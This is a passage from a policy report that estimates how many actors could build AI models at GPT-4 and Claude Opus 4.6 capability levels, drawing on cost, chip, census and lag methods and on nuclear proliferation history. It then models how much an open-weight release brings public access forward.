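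The compute figures support his distinction. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s perform about 2.3×10^24 operations in 90 days, which is too few to train a base model like Qwen2.5-72B. Training the largest student on one pass of the R1 examples takes less than a thousandth of those operations.

Sources also disagree about which skills a student can learn. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's weakness in building exploits might come from learning from a teacher that refuses to show that skill. Anthropic reports from its own research that a student can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the teacher's answers contain little about those subjects, because it learns to reason better in general. Both effects could occur together, with better reasoning raising a student's cyber skills but not to the teacher's level. Nobody has shown which mattered more for Kimi K3.

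### What further training costs

DeepSeek's four Qwen2.5 students also show how little compute it takes to build on released weights, since Alibaba had already trained the base models. At six operations per parameter per token, one pass through 4 billion tokens takes about 7.7×10^20 FLOP for the 32-billion-parameter student. If Alibaba trained that student's base model on as much text as the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the base took about 3.5×10^24 FLOP.

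| Step | Training compute | H100-hours at 40% utilisation | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the base from scratch | 3.5×10^24 FLOP | 2.4 million | $4.9 million |
| Further training, one pass | 7.7×10^20 FLOP | 530 | $1,100 |

The second step is about 4,500 times cheaper than the first, and it would still be far cheaper if several passes multiplied its cost a few times. The answers may cost more than the training, since 4 billion tokens cost $40,000 at an assumed $10 per million. Two months' pay for an engineer earning $330,000 a year is $55,000, which is more than either.

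The further training took about 0.02% of the original compute, far below the one-third threshold at which the EU AI Act treats an organisation that modifies a model as a new provider. Thousands of organisations could afford that further training, but very few of them could have trained the base model.

A developer can also improve released weights without a teacher model, by training them through trial and error on its own tasks. This costs more and takes more skill than copying a teacher's answers, but the developer doesn't risk losing access to the teacher partway through.

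The release of the next base model is less certain. Judging by the lags Epoch AI has measured, a suitable base for a fixed capability level usually appears within a year, but only because a few companies keep releasing weights. Their policies change often. According to Epoch AI's April analysis, Alibaba was releasing most of its models but keeping its best ones closed, and Meta seemed to be retreating from open releases after championing them. Baidu had moved toward open releases after seeing R1's success.

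### Independent and dependent builders

An actor that cannot reach a capability level without a teacher model or a released base model is a *dependent builder*. It does not belong in the builder count, N(t), because it depends on what other actors decide to sell or publish.

The word "cannot" matters because many capable developers use shortcuts they could do without. A company that could pre-train its own base model may download one to save three months. It remains an independent builder, though the resulting model is not an independent build. Naver Cloud used the same reasoning when it claimed that it could swap in its own encoder at any time. A small company that can afford only the $1,100 step is a dependent builder, even if the base model it downloads is well below the target level and it does the rest of the work itself.

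In the earlier invented example, 14 actors could build model M independently, and another 36 could reach its level with help. Of those 36, ten have their own base model but need a teacher model, six need a released base model but can do the rest themselves, and 20 need both. No model at M's level has open weights yet, so the released base model is somewhat weaker than M.

| Teacher available | Released base available | Independent builders | Dependent builders | Total |
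|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 14 | 36 | 50 |
| no | yes | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| yes | no | 14 | 10 | 24 |
| no | no | 14 | 0 | 14 |

The total falls from 50 to 20 if all suitable teachers become unavailable, and from 50 to 24 if no suitable base exists. The number of independent builders stays at 14 in both cases. Reporting only "50 actors" would hide that 36 of them depend on decisions that a handful of companies could reverse.

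In practice, some actors get around restrictions. If half of those that need a teacher keep their access, for example through resellers, the total is 35 instead of 20. A restriction by one company alone may reduce the total even less, because distillers can switch teachers, as Moonshot reportedly did. Access is easier to control when a company does not sell a model to the public. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which are not generally available.

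An open release at M's level ends the company's control. Anyone can then use the model as a teacher, train it further or run it as it is, and no provider can cut them off. The number of dependent builders is then no longer useful for estimating who can get a model at M's level.

Restrictions may also delay an actor without permanently excluding it. The ten actors with their own base might become independent builders some months later, as better methods make up for the missing teacher. The 20 that lack both a teacher and a base would take much longer because they would first have to learn to pre-train a model.

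Developers such as Moonshot and Alibaba probably belong with the first group, if they are dependent at all. They pre-train large models themselves, and losing their teacher models reportedly delays them. A careful count at GPT-5's level in April 2026 would therefore give four to six independent builders. The true figure depends on how far each of these developers would have got by then without Claude, which nobody outside the companies can measure.

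At the frontier, the dependent count is close to zero. Distillers can start only once a stronger model is available, and by the time they have collected its answers and trained a student, the stronger model's developer has usually built a better one. A distiller can still take the lead if it adds better methods or more compute of its own, but then it needs most of the abilities of an independent builder.

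## Combining the methods into one estimate

By the end of 2026, about 120 actors could probably independently build a model as good as the original GPT-4, and about 11 could match Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The plausible ranges are wide, from 40 to 380 for GPT-4 and from 3 to 23 for Opus 4.6. These counts are this report's own calculations, and they rely on judgement where data are missing.

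Opus 4.6 is a useful second level because British and American government testers have both compared later models with it. Anthropic announced a stronger model, Mythos Preview, two months after releasing Opus 4.6. The 11 actors are therefore those able to match Opus 4.6 ten months after its release, and fewer could match the best model of late 2026.

### What each level costs

The calculation for GPT-4's level starts from the original training compute and applies an assumed catch-up rate of 6x a year in the cheap case, 3x in the middle case and 2x in the expensive case.

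Anthropic has not disclosed the training compute of Opus 4.6. Epoch AI has a speculative estimate of 1.5×10^26 FLOP for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, and thinks the true figure is probably between 5×10^25 and 2×10^26. The cheap case uses 5×10^25, the middle case uses 1.5×10^26, and the expensive case uses Grok 4's training compute, 5×10^26. Faster catch-up rates are credible here because only ten months have passed, so the cheap, middle and expensive cases use 10x, 6x and 3x.

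A rented H100 costs $2.60 an hour in all three cases, which includes the price rise of early 2026. The whole project takes two, three or five times the compute of the final run, depending on the case. Staff cost $330,000 per person per year. A model at GPT-4's level takes 2, 8 or 15 person-years, and one at Opus 4.6's level takes 30, 100 or 300.

| Level and case | Final run (FLOP) | H100s for 90 days | Cost of final run | Cost of project |
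|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, cheap | 2.5×10^22 | 8 | $46,000 | $0.8 million |
| GPT-4, middle | 3.4×10^23 | 110 | $620,000 | $4.5 million |
| GPT-4, expensive | 1.6×10^24 | 500 | $2.8 million | $19 million |
| Opus 4.6, cheap | 7.3×10^24 | 2,400 | $13 million | $36 million |
| Opus 4.6, middle | 3.4×10^25 | 11,000 | $61 million | $220 million |
| Opus 4.6, expensive | 2.0×10^26 | 64,000 | $360 million | $1.9 billion |

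The totals leave out the cost of bought data and practice tasks, which would add little for a model at GPT-4's level but perhaps tens of millions of dollars for one at Opus 4.6's level.

### From money to builders

In the next two tables, each column counts only the actors that passed the previous test. The first two columns give middle estimates. The third gives low, middle and high estimates of the number of builders, and the last counts actors whose models already show the ability.

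GPT-4's level, end of 2026:

| Class of actor | Can pay | Can also get chips | Also have the skill (low / middle / high) | Have shown it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading US laboratories | 5 | 5 | 5 / 5 / 5 | 5 |
| Chinese laboratories | 40 | 35 | 10 / 20 / 35 | 6 |
| Other companies | 5,000 | 3,000 | 20 / 70 / 250 | 4 |
| State programmes | 150 | 80 | 3 / 10 / 30 | 0 |
| Universities | 300 | 150 | 2 / 15 / 60 | 0 |
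| Criminal or militant groups | 20 | 5 | 0 / 0 / 3 | 0 |
| Total | about 5,500 | about 3,300 | 40 / 120 / 383 | 15 |

The figure of 5,000 companies is in line with Cottier's guess that thousands could have paid to replicate GPT-3. The table assumes that 2,000 of them could not get chips. That may be too many, because 110 H100s are easy to rent. Even the 500 H100s needed in the expensive case are few enough that American rules would let a Chinese company rent them abroad without a licence.

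Skill excludes a far larger share of actors than chips do, and there is less evidence about it. In the middle case, matching GPT-4 takes about as much compute as training GPT-3 did, so the estimate starts from developers that have completed a run of that size. Interpolating between Epoch AI's counts gives about 180 such models by mid-2025, or 60 to 90 developers at two to three models each. Some of these developers used methods too weak to match GPT-4, but more developers have appeared since then, and others could do such a run but haven't tried. The middle count is 120, on the assumption that the new and untried developers outnumber those with weak methods.

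Companies make up most of the total because they have built nearly all large models so far. Universities and state programmes get a larger share than their record suggests, since a $4.5 million project is not much bigger than the French computing grant for BLOOM. A state that only sponsors a company's model does not count separately.

For criminal and militant groups, the middle estimate is zero. A large criminal group might have the money, and at this scale it could probably rent chips through a front company. But it would have to recruit people who have trained large models and keep them working together for months, when it could download a better model for free. The high estimate of three allows for a group that already employs such people.

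The last column is a minimum. It consists of the twelve developers Epoch AI had found above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, plus DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. For some of the twelve, such as Aramco, the evidence is estimated compute, not measured capability.

Claude Opus 4.6's level, end of 2026:

| Class of actor | Can pay | Can also get chips | Also have the skill (low / middle / high) | Have shown it |
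|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading US laboratories | 5 | 5 | 3 / 5 / 5 | 3 |
| Chinese laboratories | 12 | 8 | 0 / 4 / 8 | 2 |
| Other companies | 800 | 40 | 0 / 2 / 8 | 0 |
| State programmes | 40 | 10 | 0 / 0 / 2 | 0 |
| Universities | 10 | 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 |
| Criminal or militant groups | 0 | 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 |
| Total | about 870 | about 60 | 3 / 11 / 23 | 5 |

Here chips are a serious obstacle. An oil company or a bank could spend $220 million, but it would have to find 11,000 H100s that the largest developers have not already booked, plus more chips for its experiments. Companies that already own chips and employ researchers, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, are the most likely to succeed.

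Anthropic and OpenAI clearly have models at this level. Google almost certainly does too, since it reached GPT-5's level before Anthropic did. The two Chinese laboratories are Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, and Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3. Both models are stronger than GLM-5.2, which matched Opus 4.6 on hacking tests.

The low count is three, although five actors appear to have shown the ability. It excludes both Chinese laboratories because each may have needed a teacher model to get that far, or may fall short of Opus 4.6 on a wider range of private tests.

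### Why money, chips and skill go together

The same actors tend to have the money, the chips and the skill, because a rich technology company can buy chips and engineers want to work where the chips are. Separately estimating the share of all actors that has each of the three, then multiplying those shares, therefore gives far too low a count.

Take 1,000 invented companies, of which 100 can pay for a project and 50 have a capable team:

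| | Capable team | No capable team | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can pay | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Cannot pay | 10 | 890 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

If money and skill were independent, 10% of the 50 capable teams, or five, would be at companies that can pay. The table shows 40, eight times as many. The overlap can be at most 50, the size of the smaller group. Adding a third requirement makes the error from assuming independence worse. If 100 companies can also get the chips, multiplying the shares gives an estimate of 0.5 companies, although up to 50 could meet all three requirements.

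The tables for GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 avoid this by taking the requirements in order:

N = A × P(chips | money) × P(skill | money and chips)

A is the number of actors that can pay. The second term is the share of those actors that can get chips, and the third is the share of actors with both money and chips that also have the skill. For a model at GPT-4's level, the estimate is 5,500 × 0.59 × 0.037, or about 120 actors.

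Multiplying the low ends of the ranges together, or the high ends, makes the combined range too wide if the errors are independent. Suppose each of the three terms could be wrong by a factor of three. Multiplying the three low ends gives a result 27 times smaller than the central estimate, but independent errors would partly cancel, and the combined error would typically be a factor of 3^√3, or about 6.7.

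But the errors are partly correlated. If the catch-up rate is slower than expected, a builder needs more money and chips, and its staff have to manage a larger run. Each low count therefore assumes the expensive case throughout its column, and each high count assumes the cheap case. Adding up the low counts of the six classes is also reasonable, because a slow catch-up rate would reduce most of them at once.

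### Why the four methods disagree

The cost, chip, census and lag methods give very different answers when used alone:

| Method | GPT-4's level | Opus 4.6's level |
|---|---|---|
| Cost: actors that can pay | 5,500 | 870 |
| Chips: actors that can pay and get chips | 3,300 | 60 |
| Lag: extrapolated from GPT-5's followers | 28 | 7 |
| Census: actors with a model that shows it | 15 | 5 |
| Combined estimate | 120 | 11 |

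The lag figures come from extending the pace at which builders appeared after GPT-5, when their number rose from one to six in 8.4 months. That is about 0.6 new builders a month, which gives seven builders after ten months and 28 after 45. A constant rate probably underestimates the number of builders for an old capability level, because Rahman and colleagues found that once someone had trained a model at a given scale of compute, others followed at an increasing rate.

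The cost method gives the highest count because it includes every organisation with a large enough budget, and most of these neither want to train a model nor have the staff to do it. The census gives the lowest count because it includes only actors that have built a model and disclosed it.

The combined estimate is eight times the census count for GPT-4 and about twice the count for Opus 4.6. A company gains little from building a GPT-4 equivalent in 2026 because it can download a better model. As a capability level ages, more actors become able to reach it but fewer have a reason to, so the census misses a growing share of capable actors. Developers who can reach a recent level usually want to compete, and their models soon appear in the census.

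The count for Opus 4.6 has better support than the count for GPT-4. For Opus 4.6, the lag and census methods give seven and five, fairly close to the combined estimate of 11, and some of the likely builders are known by name. The GPT-4 estimate of 120 depends almost entirely on the judgement that about 4% of the actors with money and chips also have the skill to build the model. If the share were 2%, the count would be about 65.

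### A test on GPT-3's level

GPT-3 is old enough that estimates from such methods can be compared with what happened. Cottier found eleven developers with a GPT-3-like model by September 2022. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that 29 organisations had trained a model with more compute than GPT-3 by spring 2024. Both figures exclude actors that could have built such a model but didn't.

One way to run the test is to apply a ratio from the 2026 estimate, in which 15 of the 5,500 actors that can pay for a GPT-4 equivalent (about 0.27%) have shown that they can build one. Cottier guessed that thousands of companies could pay for a GPT-3 replication in 2022. If the number was 3,000, the ratio gives eight builders. By Cottier's rule of thumb, a threefold fall in cost lets ten times as many actors afford the project. That would raise the number to 30,000 in 2024, and the ratio would give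 82 builders.

| Method | September 2022 | Spring 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 11 | 29 |
| Fixed share of actors that can pay | 8 | 82 |
| Pace of GPT-5's followers | 17 | 28 |
| Cottier's forecast, ignoring skill | starting point: 10 | 110 (by August) |
| Cottier's forecast, allowing for skill | starting point: 10 | 30 (by August) |

The fixed share fits 2022 well but gives nearly three times too many builders in 2024, because the number of actors that could pay for a model grew much faster than the number that built one. The same gap would probably open at GPT-4's level if costs turned out lower than expected. In the low-cost case, a model costs less than a fifth as much as in the middle case, so by Cottier's rule nearly forty times as many actors could pay for it. The high count is only about three times the middle one because skill would not spread that quickly.

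The lag method overestimates the number of actors in 2022 and gets 2024 almost exactly right, largely by luck. The first developers to match GPT-5 were already training models close to its level, while most of the first to match GPT-3 had to decide that large language models were worth building.

The cost did fall by the assumed amount. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020. In *Mosaic LLMs* (2022), Venigalla and Li claimed that their start-up, MosaicML, could deliver the same quality for under $500,000. MosaicML sold training services, so it had a reason to quote a low price. But SiliconANGLE's *MosaicML releases open-source 30B parameter AI model for enterprise applications* (2023) reported that the company released a model in June 2023 that it said surpassed the original GPT-3 with about a sixth of the parameters. A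 list of famous laboratories made in 2020 would have missed a start-up that sold training services.

The census method has had a test of its own. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, made the April 2025 forecast of model numbers and also ran their method on past years:

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models above 10^23 FLOP, observed | 2 | 9 | 29 | 54 |
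| Median estimate | 1 | 13 | 29 | 54 |
| 90% interval | 0–4 | 8–27 | 19–60 | 36–128 |
| Models within a factor of ten of the largest run, observed | 7 | 19 | 16 | 11 |
| Median estimate | 12 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

If developers averaged two to three models each, the 29 models of 2022 came from 10 to 15 developers, which fits the 11 that Cottier found. The 54 models of 2023 would have come from 18 to 27 developers, a little below the 29 organisations counted the following spring.

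The close match in the upper rows is weaker evidence than it looks. Kumar and Manning fitted their method to data from 2017 to 2023, then tested it on years included in that data. The test also counts only models, so it can't show how well the method predicts the number of actors.

The observed figures still help distinguish the two main questions. Between 2020 and 2023, the number of models above a fixed threshold rose from 2 to 54. The number near the largest run rose and then fell, and the method was off by about a factor of two in 2021.

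### Ability and intention: the nuclear forecasts

None of these tests can measure how many actors could have built a model but chose not to. Nuclear weapons offer a longer record of the difference between how many actors could build something and how many did. In March 1963, President Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Kennedy 1963, *The President's News Conference*). By 1975, there were at most seven: the original four (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France), China, India (which had tested a device in 1974) and Israel (which has never confirmed its weapons). Nine states have nuclear weapons today.

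American intelligence agencies looked at ability more systematically. Three months after Kennedy spoke, the CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963) named eight more countries that had the physical and financial resources to develop usable nuclear weapons within ten years. It also estimated how long each would need to test a first device after deciding to:

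| Country | Estimated time after a decision | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 1–2 years | built none |
| Israel | 2–3 years | probably armed by the late 1960s |
| Sweden | 2–3 years | built none |
| West Germany | 4–5 years | built none |
| India | 4–5 years | tested a device in 1974 |
| Italy | 5–6 years | built none |
| Japan | 5–6 years | built none |
| China | already started; test possible in 1964 | tested in October 1964 |

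Three of the eight went on to build a device. Technical readiness was a poor predictor of which ones would. Canada was closest but never built one, and India built one while Sweden did not, even though India needed more time. Political scientists use the term *nuclear latency* for the position of countries like Canada, which could build a weapon but have not.

The agencies expected this. They judged that political determination and strategic aims would matter more than wealth or technical skill, and that only China had begun a weapons programme. An earlier assessment, *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 4–3–61* (1961), had named Sweden and India as countries that might decide to build weapons in time to have them before 1971. Sweden could have exploded a device by 1965 or 1966 if it had decided to in 1963, but it never went ahead. In *A Way of Thinking About Nuclear Proliferation* (1964),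 an internal US government memorandum, Rostow argued that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons required looking at the specific factors behind each country's decision.

Kennedy's figures were too high even as a count of countries able to build nuclear weapons. The four existing powers and the CIA's eight candidates make twelve, fewer than the 15 or 20 he feared by 1975. But he was describing what might happen without a test ban, and governments responded to the danger by signing a limited test ban in August 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. The US government's Committee on Nuclear Proliferation concluded that a major American effort could halt or slow the spread. An unknown share of the difference between forecast and outcome may therefore be due to the forecast itself.

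The nuclear record supports counting the intention to build an AI model separately from the ability, and it suggests that the number of builders can change suddenly. The CIA expected West Germany to become more interested in building nuclear weapons if it began to doubt that its allies would use theirs to defend it. Similarly, an actor that can rent or download a good model has little reason to build one until it fears losing access. South Korea's AI programme shows that some governments already want a model of their own. If American companies restricted access to their best models, the number of builders could grow without any actor becoming more capable.

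The nuclear comparison also fails because the incentives differ. Giving up nuclear weapons saves a government a great deal of money and often wins it approval abroad, but a company that decides not to build models loses customers to its competitors. No comparable treaty or taboo discourages AI developers. Among actors able to build a commercially valuable model, the share that do so should therefore be higher than the three in eight for nuclear weapons, at least while the model is still worth selling.

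Nuclear weapons also differ from AI in how quickly the cost of entry falls. The CIA estimated that a minimal programme of one or two weapons a year would cost $140 million to $180 million up to the first test. It expected cost to become less of a barrier as materials and knowledge spread. The change it expected was far smaller than the threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed AI capability. Few countries joined the list of candidates in any one year, while a count of AI builders can be out of date within months.

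AI development is also harder to detect than nuclear weapons development. A nuclear test is difficult to hide, and a weapons programme needs special materials and large plants. A training run on 110 H100s looks like ordinary computing, so the number of secret builders at GPT-4's level could exceed the number of secret nuclear programmes at any time.

The largest difference is that a single developer who publishes a model's weights supplies everyone at once, including actors far too poor or unskilled to appear in the count. A state that builds a bomb can arm other states only by handing over materials, designs or finished weapons.

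## How the count changes what an open release adds

Suppose a developer has a model and nobody has yet published an equally capable one. If the developer keeps the weights private, everyone else has to wait until another actor publishes an equivalent. Releasing them brings open access forward by the length of that wait, which depends on how many other actors can build such a model and how likely they are to publish it.

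### The expected wait

Suppose N other actors could produce an equivalent model, and each publishes one with probability r in any given month. The probability that none of them publishes in a given month is (1 − r)^N, which is close to e^(−rN) when r is small. With ten actors and r at 2%, this probability is about 82%.

Over several months these probabilities multiply, so the exponents add up. If the number of able actors changes over time, the probability that the public still has no such model after t months is

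S(t) = exp(−r × ∫ N(s) ds), integrating from 0 to t

The integral counts actor-months. Ten actors over six months make 60 actor-months, which at 2% leaves a 30% chance that nobody has published. The expected wait, W, is the area under this curve:

W = ∫ S(t) dt, integrating from 0 to infinity

If N stays fixed, this simplifies to W = 1/(r × N). The table gives the wait in months for three values of r:

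| Other able actors | r = 0.5% | r = 2% | r = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 25 | 5 |
| 10 | 20 | 5 | 1 |
| 40 | 5 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 2, doubling every six months | 18 | 10 | 3.5 |

The wait can differ widely from the average. If two actors each have a 2% monthly chance of publishing, there is an even chance that at least one publishes within 17 months, but a 37% chance that neither has after 25. Growth in N matters most where the wait would otherwise be long. At a 0.5% monthly chance, growth from two actors cuts the average wait from 100 months to 18, because the number of able actors passes ten after 14 months and keeps doubling.

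Errors in N lead directly to errors in W. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6's level ran from 3 to 23 actors. With r at 2% a month, that range gives a wait of 2 to 17 months, before allowing for uncertainty in r.

N in this formula is also slightly broader than the builder count, N(t), which leaves out distillers and actors that build on released weights. These actors can publish models too, so a calculation of the wait should include them for as long as they have access to the models they rely on. A developer that keeps its weights private but sells access to the model may therefore shorten the wait, because distillers can train on the model's outputs.

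Leaks shorten the wait further. Bernardi and colleagues note that Meta's first Llama model leaked online one week after the company made it available to researchers on request. If two actors each have a 2% chance of releasing a model in a given month, an overall 1% monthly chance of a public leak cuts the average wait from 25 months to 20.

### What builders gain and what everyone else gains

An open release saves an able builder at most the cost and time of building the model. In the earlier invented example, model M cost $60 million, and six of the 14 able builders had already built it. If four of the other eight were planning to build it, the release saves them up to $240 million together and several months of work. The remaining four save nothing, because they had no plan to spend the money.

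Everyone else gains the use of the weights until the next release or leak would have supplied them. Adding the two gives

contribution = saved building costs + W × v

Here v is the value of one month of open access to those who cannot build the model, minus the harm they do with it, so it can be negative. The count matters mainly through the actors in it who would publish. Doubling N halves W if the new actors are as willing to publish as the old ones, but leaves W unchanged if none of them would ever publish. If there are fourteen builders and all of them keep their weights private, the public waits indefinitely, while a single builder who plans to publish next month cuts the wait to a month.

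The size of v depends on what people can get without the weights. Many developers sell access to their private models, so the comparison is often between renting a model and owning a copy. According to AISI, a copy lets users keep their data to themselves, adapt the model to a task, rely on a version that no provider can change or withdraw, and pay only for computing. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that the bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% after moving 2,000 engineers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools to Chinese open-weight models.

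Attackers gain from the same features, since nobody can monitor these users or ban them. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the safety organisation SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many tasks that SaferAI could not finish its hacking benchmark.

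Downloading a model is also easier than running it. GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes, a hardware hurdle that Cornelißen calls brutal (*GLM-5.3*, 2026). Many of the people who gain from such a release will rent the model from a hosting company, which can refuse customers but cannot take back the weights.

### New levels and old ones

The wait, W, applies only if nobody has published an equivalent model yet, which becomes less likely the longer the capability level has existed. In the next table, two other actors can build such a model when the level first appears. Their number doubles every six months, and each has a 2% chance per month of publishing one.

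| Months since the level appeared | Other able actors | Chance that someone has published | Wait if nobody has (months) | Expected gain from a release (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0% | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| 6 | 4 | 29% | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| 12 | 8 | 65% | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 16 | 91% | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| 24 | 32 | 99% | 1.3 | under 0.1 |

The last column is the wait multiplied by the chance that nobody has published an equal model. It is useful for planning a release. On release day, a developer can check whether an equal model is already public. If one is, the release does not bring access forward. If not, the fourth column applies.

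A developer that waits a year before publishing a model therefore adds, on average, about a seventh as much open access as one that publishes immediately. The estimate that 120 actors could build a model at GPT-4's level hardly matters now, because anyone can download a better one.

The calculation has to be redone for each new frontier model. The number of models near the frontier has stayed fairly steady, so a developer that publishes the best model of 2027 has about as few rivals as one that published the best model of 2025. In this example, each such release makes access possible about ten months earlier, however many actors can match last year's model.

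How much an open release adds can vary by skill. GLM-5.3 tied with Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a general index of intelligence tests, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so its release in August 2026 added little for a user who wanted general ability. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54% in Z.ai's own tests and Kimi K3 scored 32%. GLM-5.3 was therefore ahead of its main open rival in that skill, and another open model could have taken months to catch up.

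### Unequal publishers

The formula uses the same r for every actor, but some developers are much more likely to release weights than others. Google, Anthropic and Meta all reached GPT-5's level before any open model did, and none of them published the weights. Moonshot's first model at that level was open-weight. By then the four developers had accumulated about eight actor-months between them. One release in that time suggests an r of 13%, but this average doesn't fit any of the four.

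If the group of able actors is fixed, differences in their monthly chances of releasing a model don't change the expected wait, as long as the average chance is the same. Two actors at 10% and eight at zero produce the same five-month wait as ten actors at 2%. But in a growing group, the order of arrival matters. If the unwilling actors reach the level first, N rises for months while the chance of a release stays at zero.

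A forecast for a real model should therefore start by listing the developers that usually publish their weights, then estimate when the first of them will reach that model's level of capability. The general formula is more useful for forecasts several years ahead, when nobody can name the likely publishers.

### Decisions that move together

The formula also assumes that each actor decides independently. In practice, laws, incidents and company strategies change many decisions at once.

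Suppose that ten actors face either a permissive or a restrictive situation, with equal probability. Each actor has a 3.8% chance of publishing per month in the first and a 0.2% chance in the second. The average is still 2%, but the expected wait is 2.6 months in the first situation and 50 in the second, or 26 months overall, which is five times the wait with independent decisions. The median rises much less, from about 3.5 to 6 months. Most of the increase comes from the possibility that all the actors hold back together, in which case additional capable actors shorten the wait much less than the formula suggests.

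Something like this may be happening among the leading American companies. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports the delay and describes a broader push in the industry to slow down. Nine weeks later Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Scripps News). Neither company normally publishes the weights of its best models, so the pauses do not remove likely publishers. They may still lengthen the wait, because developers cannot distill a model that is not on sale.

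Most of the strongest open models now come from Chinese companies, so a single decision by the Chinese government could affect nearly all the likely publishers. For now, Chinese policy favours publication. The Next Web reports that Xi Jinping has backed open weights while stressing human control over AI, and that Chinese rules deal more with political content and social stability than with catastrophic misuse. An American law would bind fewer of the likely publishers. Bernardi and colleagues argue that even if some countries require safeguards, others will probably remain more permissive.

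A developer that withholds a model may persuade some actors to do the same and prompt others to publish. AI21 Labs trained a model similar to GPT-2 and followed OpenAI's release schedule out of respect for its colleagues there, although it did not think the risks warranted the delay. Three years later, Meta instead released OPT-175B to researchers, arguing that restricted access to such models had held back research on them.

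### Releases that create new builders

A release also changes N. Pilz and colleagues point out that published weights let other actors avoid the cost of the original training compute. This can create more builders at the next capability level, though not at the level just released, where nobody needs to build any more.

GLM-5.3 uses the same base as GLM-5.2, and all of its improvement comes from later training, according to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*. That training more than doubled its ExploitBench score. Anyone could already download GLM-5.2's weights, so in principle another developer could have made a similar improvement without pre-training anything. But that developer would have needed practice environments like those Z.ai built with the help of AI agents, and Z.ai's skill in using them, which few actors had.

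If such a release raises the number of actors able to reach the next level from two to four, and the new actors are as willing to publish as the old ones, the expected wait for open access to that level falls from 9.8 months to 6.6. A calculation that covers only the released model leaves out this reduction of about three months.

An open release probably has little effect on the leading developers, because they already have strong base models. Most of the new builders will be followers who could not afford to pre-train a model. These followers may also be more likely to publish, since openness is one of the few ways a small developer can attract attention.

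### If everyone expects someone else to publish

Ten developers might have equally capable models, each normally with a 2% chance of being published in a given month. One developer calculates that the other nine will produce a release in 5.6 months on average, decides that holding back would achieve too little, and publishes. The others could reason the same way. If all ten do, a model this capable is public at once, although it might have stayed private for years if all ten had held back.

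Each developer is more willing to publish partly because it expects others to, so this expectation can bring about the releases it predicts. Judging each release by what it adds can also leave no developer responsible for the combined effect. If two developers publish equal models on the same day, neither release makes a difference on its own, since the other would have happened anyway, but together they may have brought access forward by a year.

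The calculation is still correct for one developer that cannot influence the others, but not for a law, industry agreement or standard that binds all ten, because such a rule changes r for everyone. The rule's effect is the difference between the wait with it and the wait without it, which can be far longer than 5.6 months.

A larger count makes collective restraint harder to maintain, because restraint by most developers achieves little if even one publishes. Bernardi and colleagues expect developers' decisions about safeguards to vary more as their number grows. If each developer has a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe to publish, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 40% with ten developers and 87% with forty.

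Supporters of open models conclude that withholding a model gives up real benefits and changes little. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, The Next Web reports. Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation told the Web Summit in Lisbon that everyone can see the vulnerabilities in an open model, which also allows people to fix them, according to Cybernews.

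The claims that withholding a model prevents little harm and that it deprives the public of large benefits are in tension. If another developer would publish in five weeks, withholding prevents only five weeks of harm and deprives the public of only five weeks of benefits. Both claims can be true only if the people who would do good with the model wait longer for it than those who would do harm.

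A state can steal a withheld model while volunteer maintainers go without it, as in Commey's example. This objection to restraint is strong for threats from capable states but weaker for threats from ordinary criminals, who mostly have to wait for a release. A developer that holds back may also lose customers or reputation, but that loss falls on the developer, and its competitors may gain what it loses.

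Henry Papadatos of SaferAI rejects Delangue's conclusion for a different reason. He says a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot. If he is right, giving both sides the same model on the same day favours the attacker, at least until the hospital catches up.

### What a delay is worth

Even if a model eventually becomes public, a delay postpones the harm and can reduce it if people use the time to prepare. Helen Toner, a researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, uses the term "adaptation buffer" in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* for the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. Pilz and colleagues similarly wrote in 2023 that measures against harm depend on the time between a leading developer's discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious or careless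 actors.

AISI applies the idea to hacking. The four-to-seven-month lag it measured gives defenders with access to the best closed models a short time to act before similar capabilities become available without safeguards. AISI warns that the measurement does not predict how soon open models will repeat the large jumps of April 2026. If a developer keeps a model's abilities secret or gives defenders no way to use it, the delay postpones the harm but does not help defenders prepare.

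How much a month is worth depends on how quickly people can remove the weakness that the model exploits. Suppose defenders remove half of the remaining exposure every two months in one field and every two years in another:

| Delay before release | Exposure left, fast field | Exposure left, slow field |
|---|---|---|
| half a month | 84% | 99% |
| 5 months | 18% | 87% |
| 10 months | 3% | 75% |
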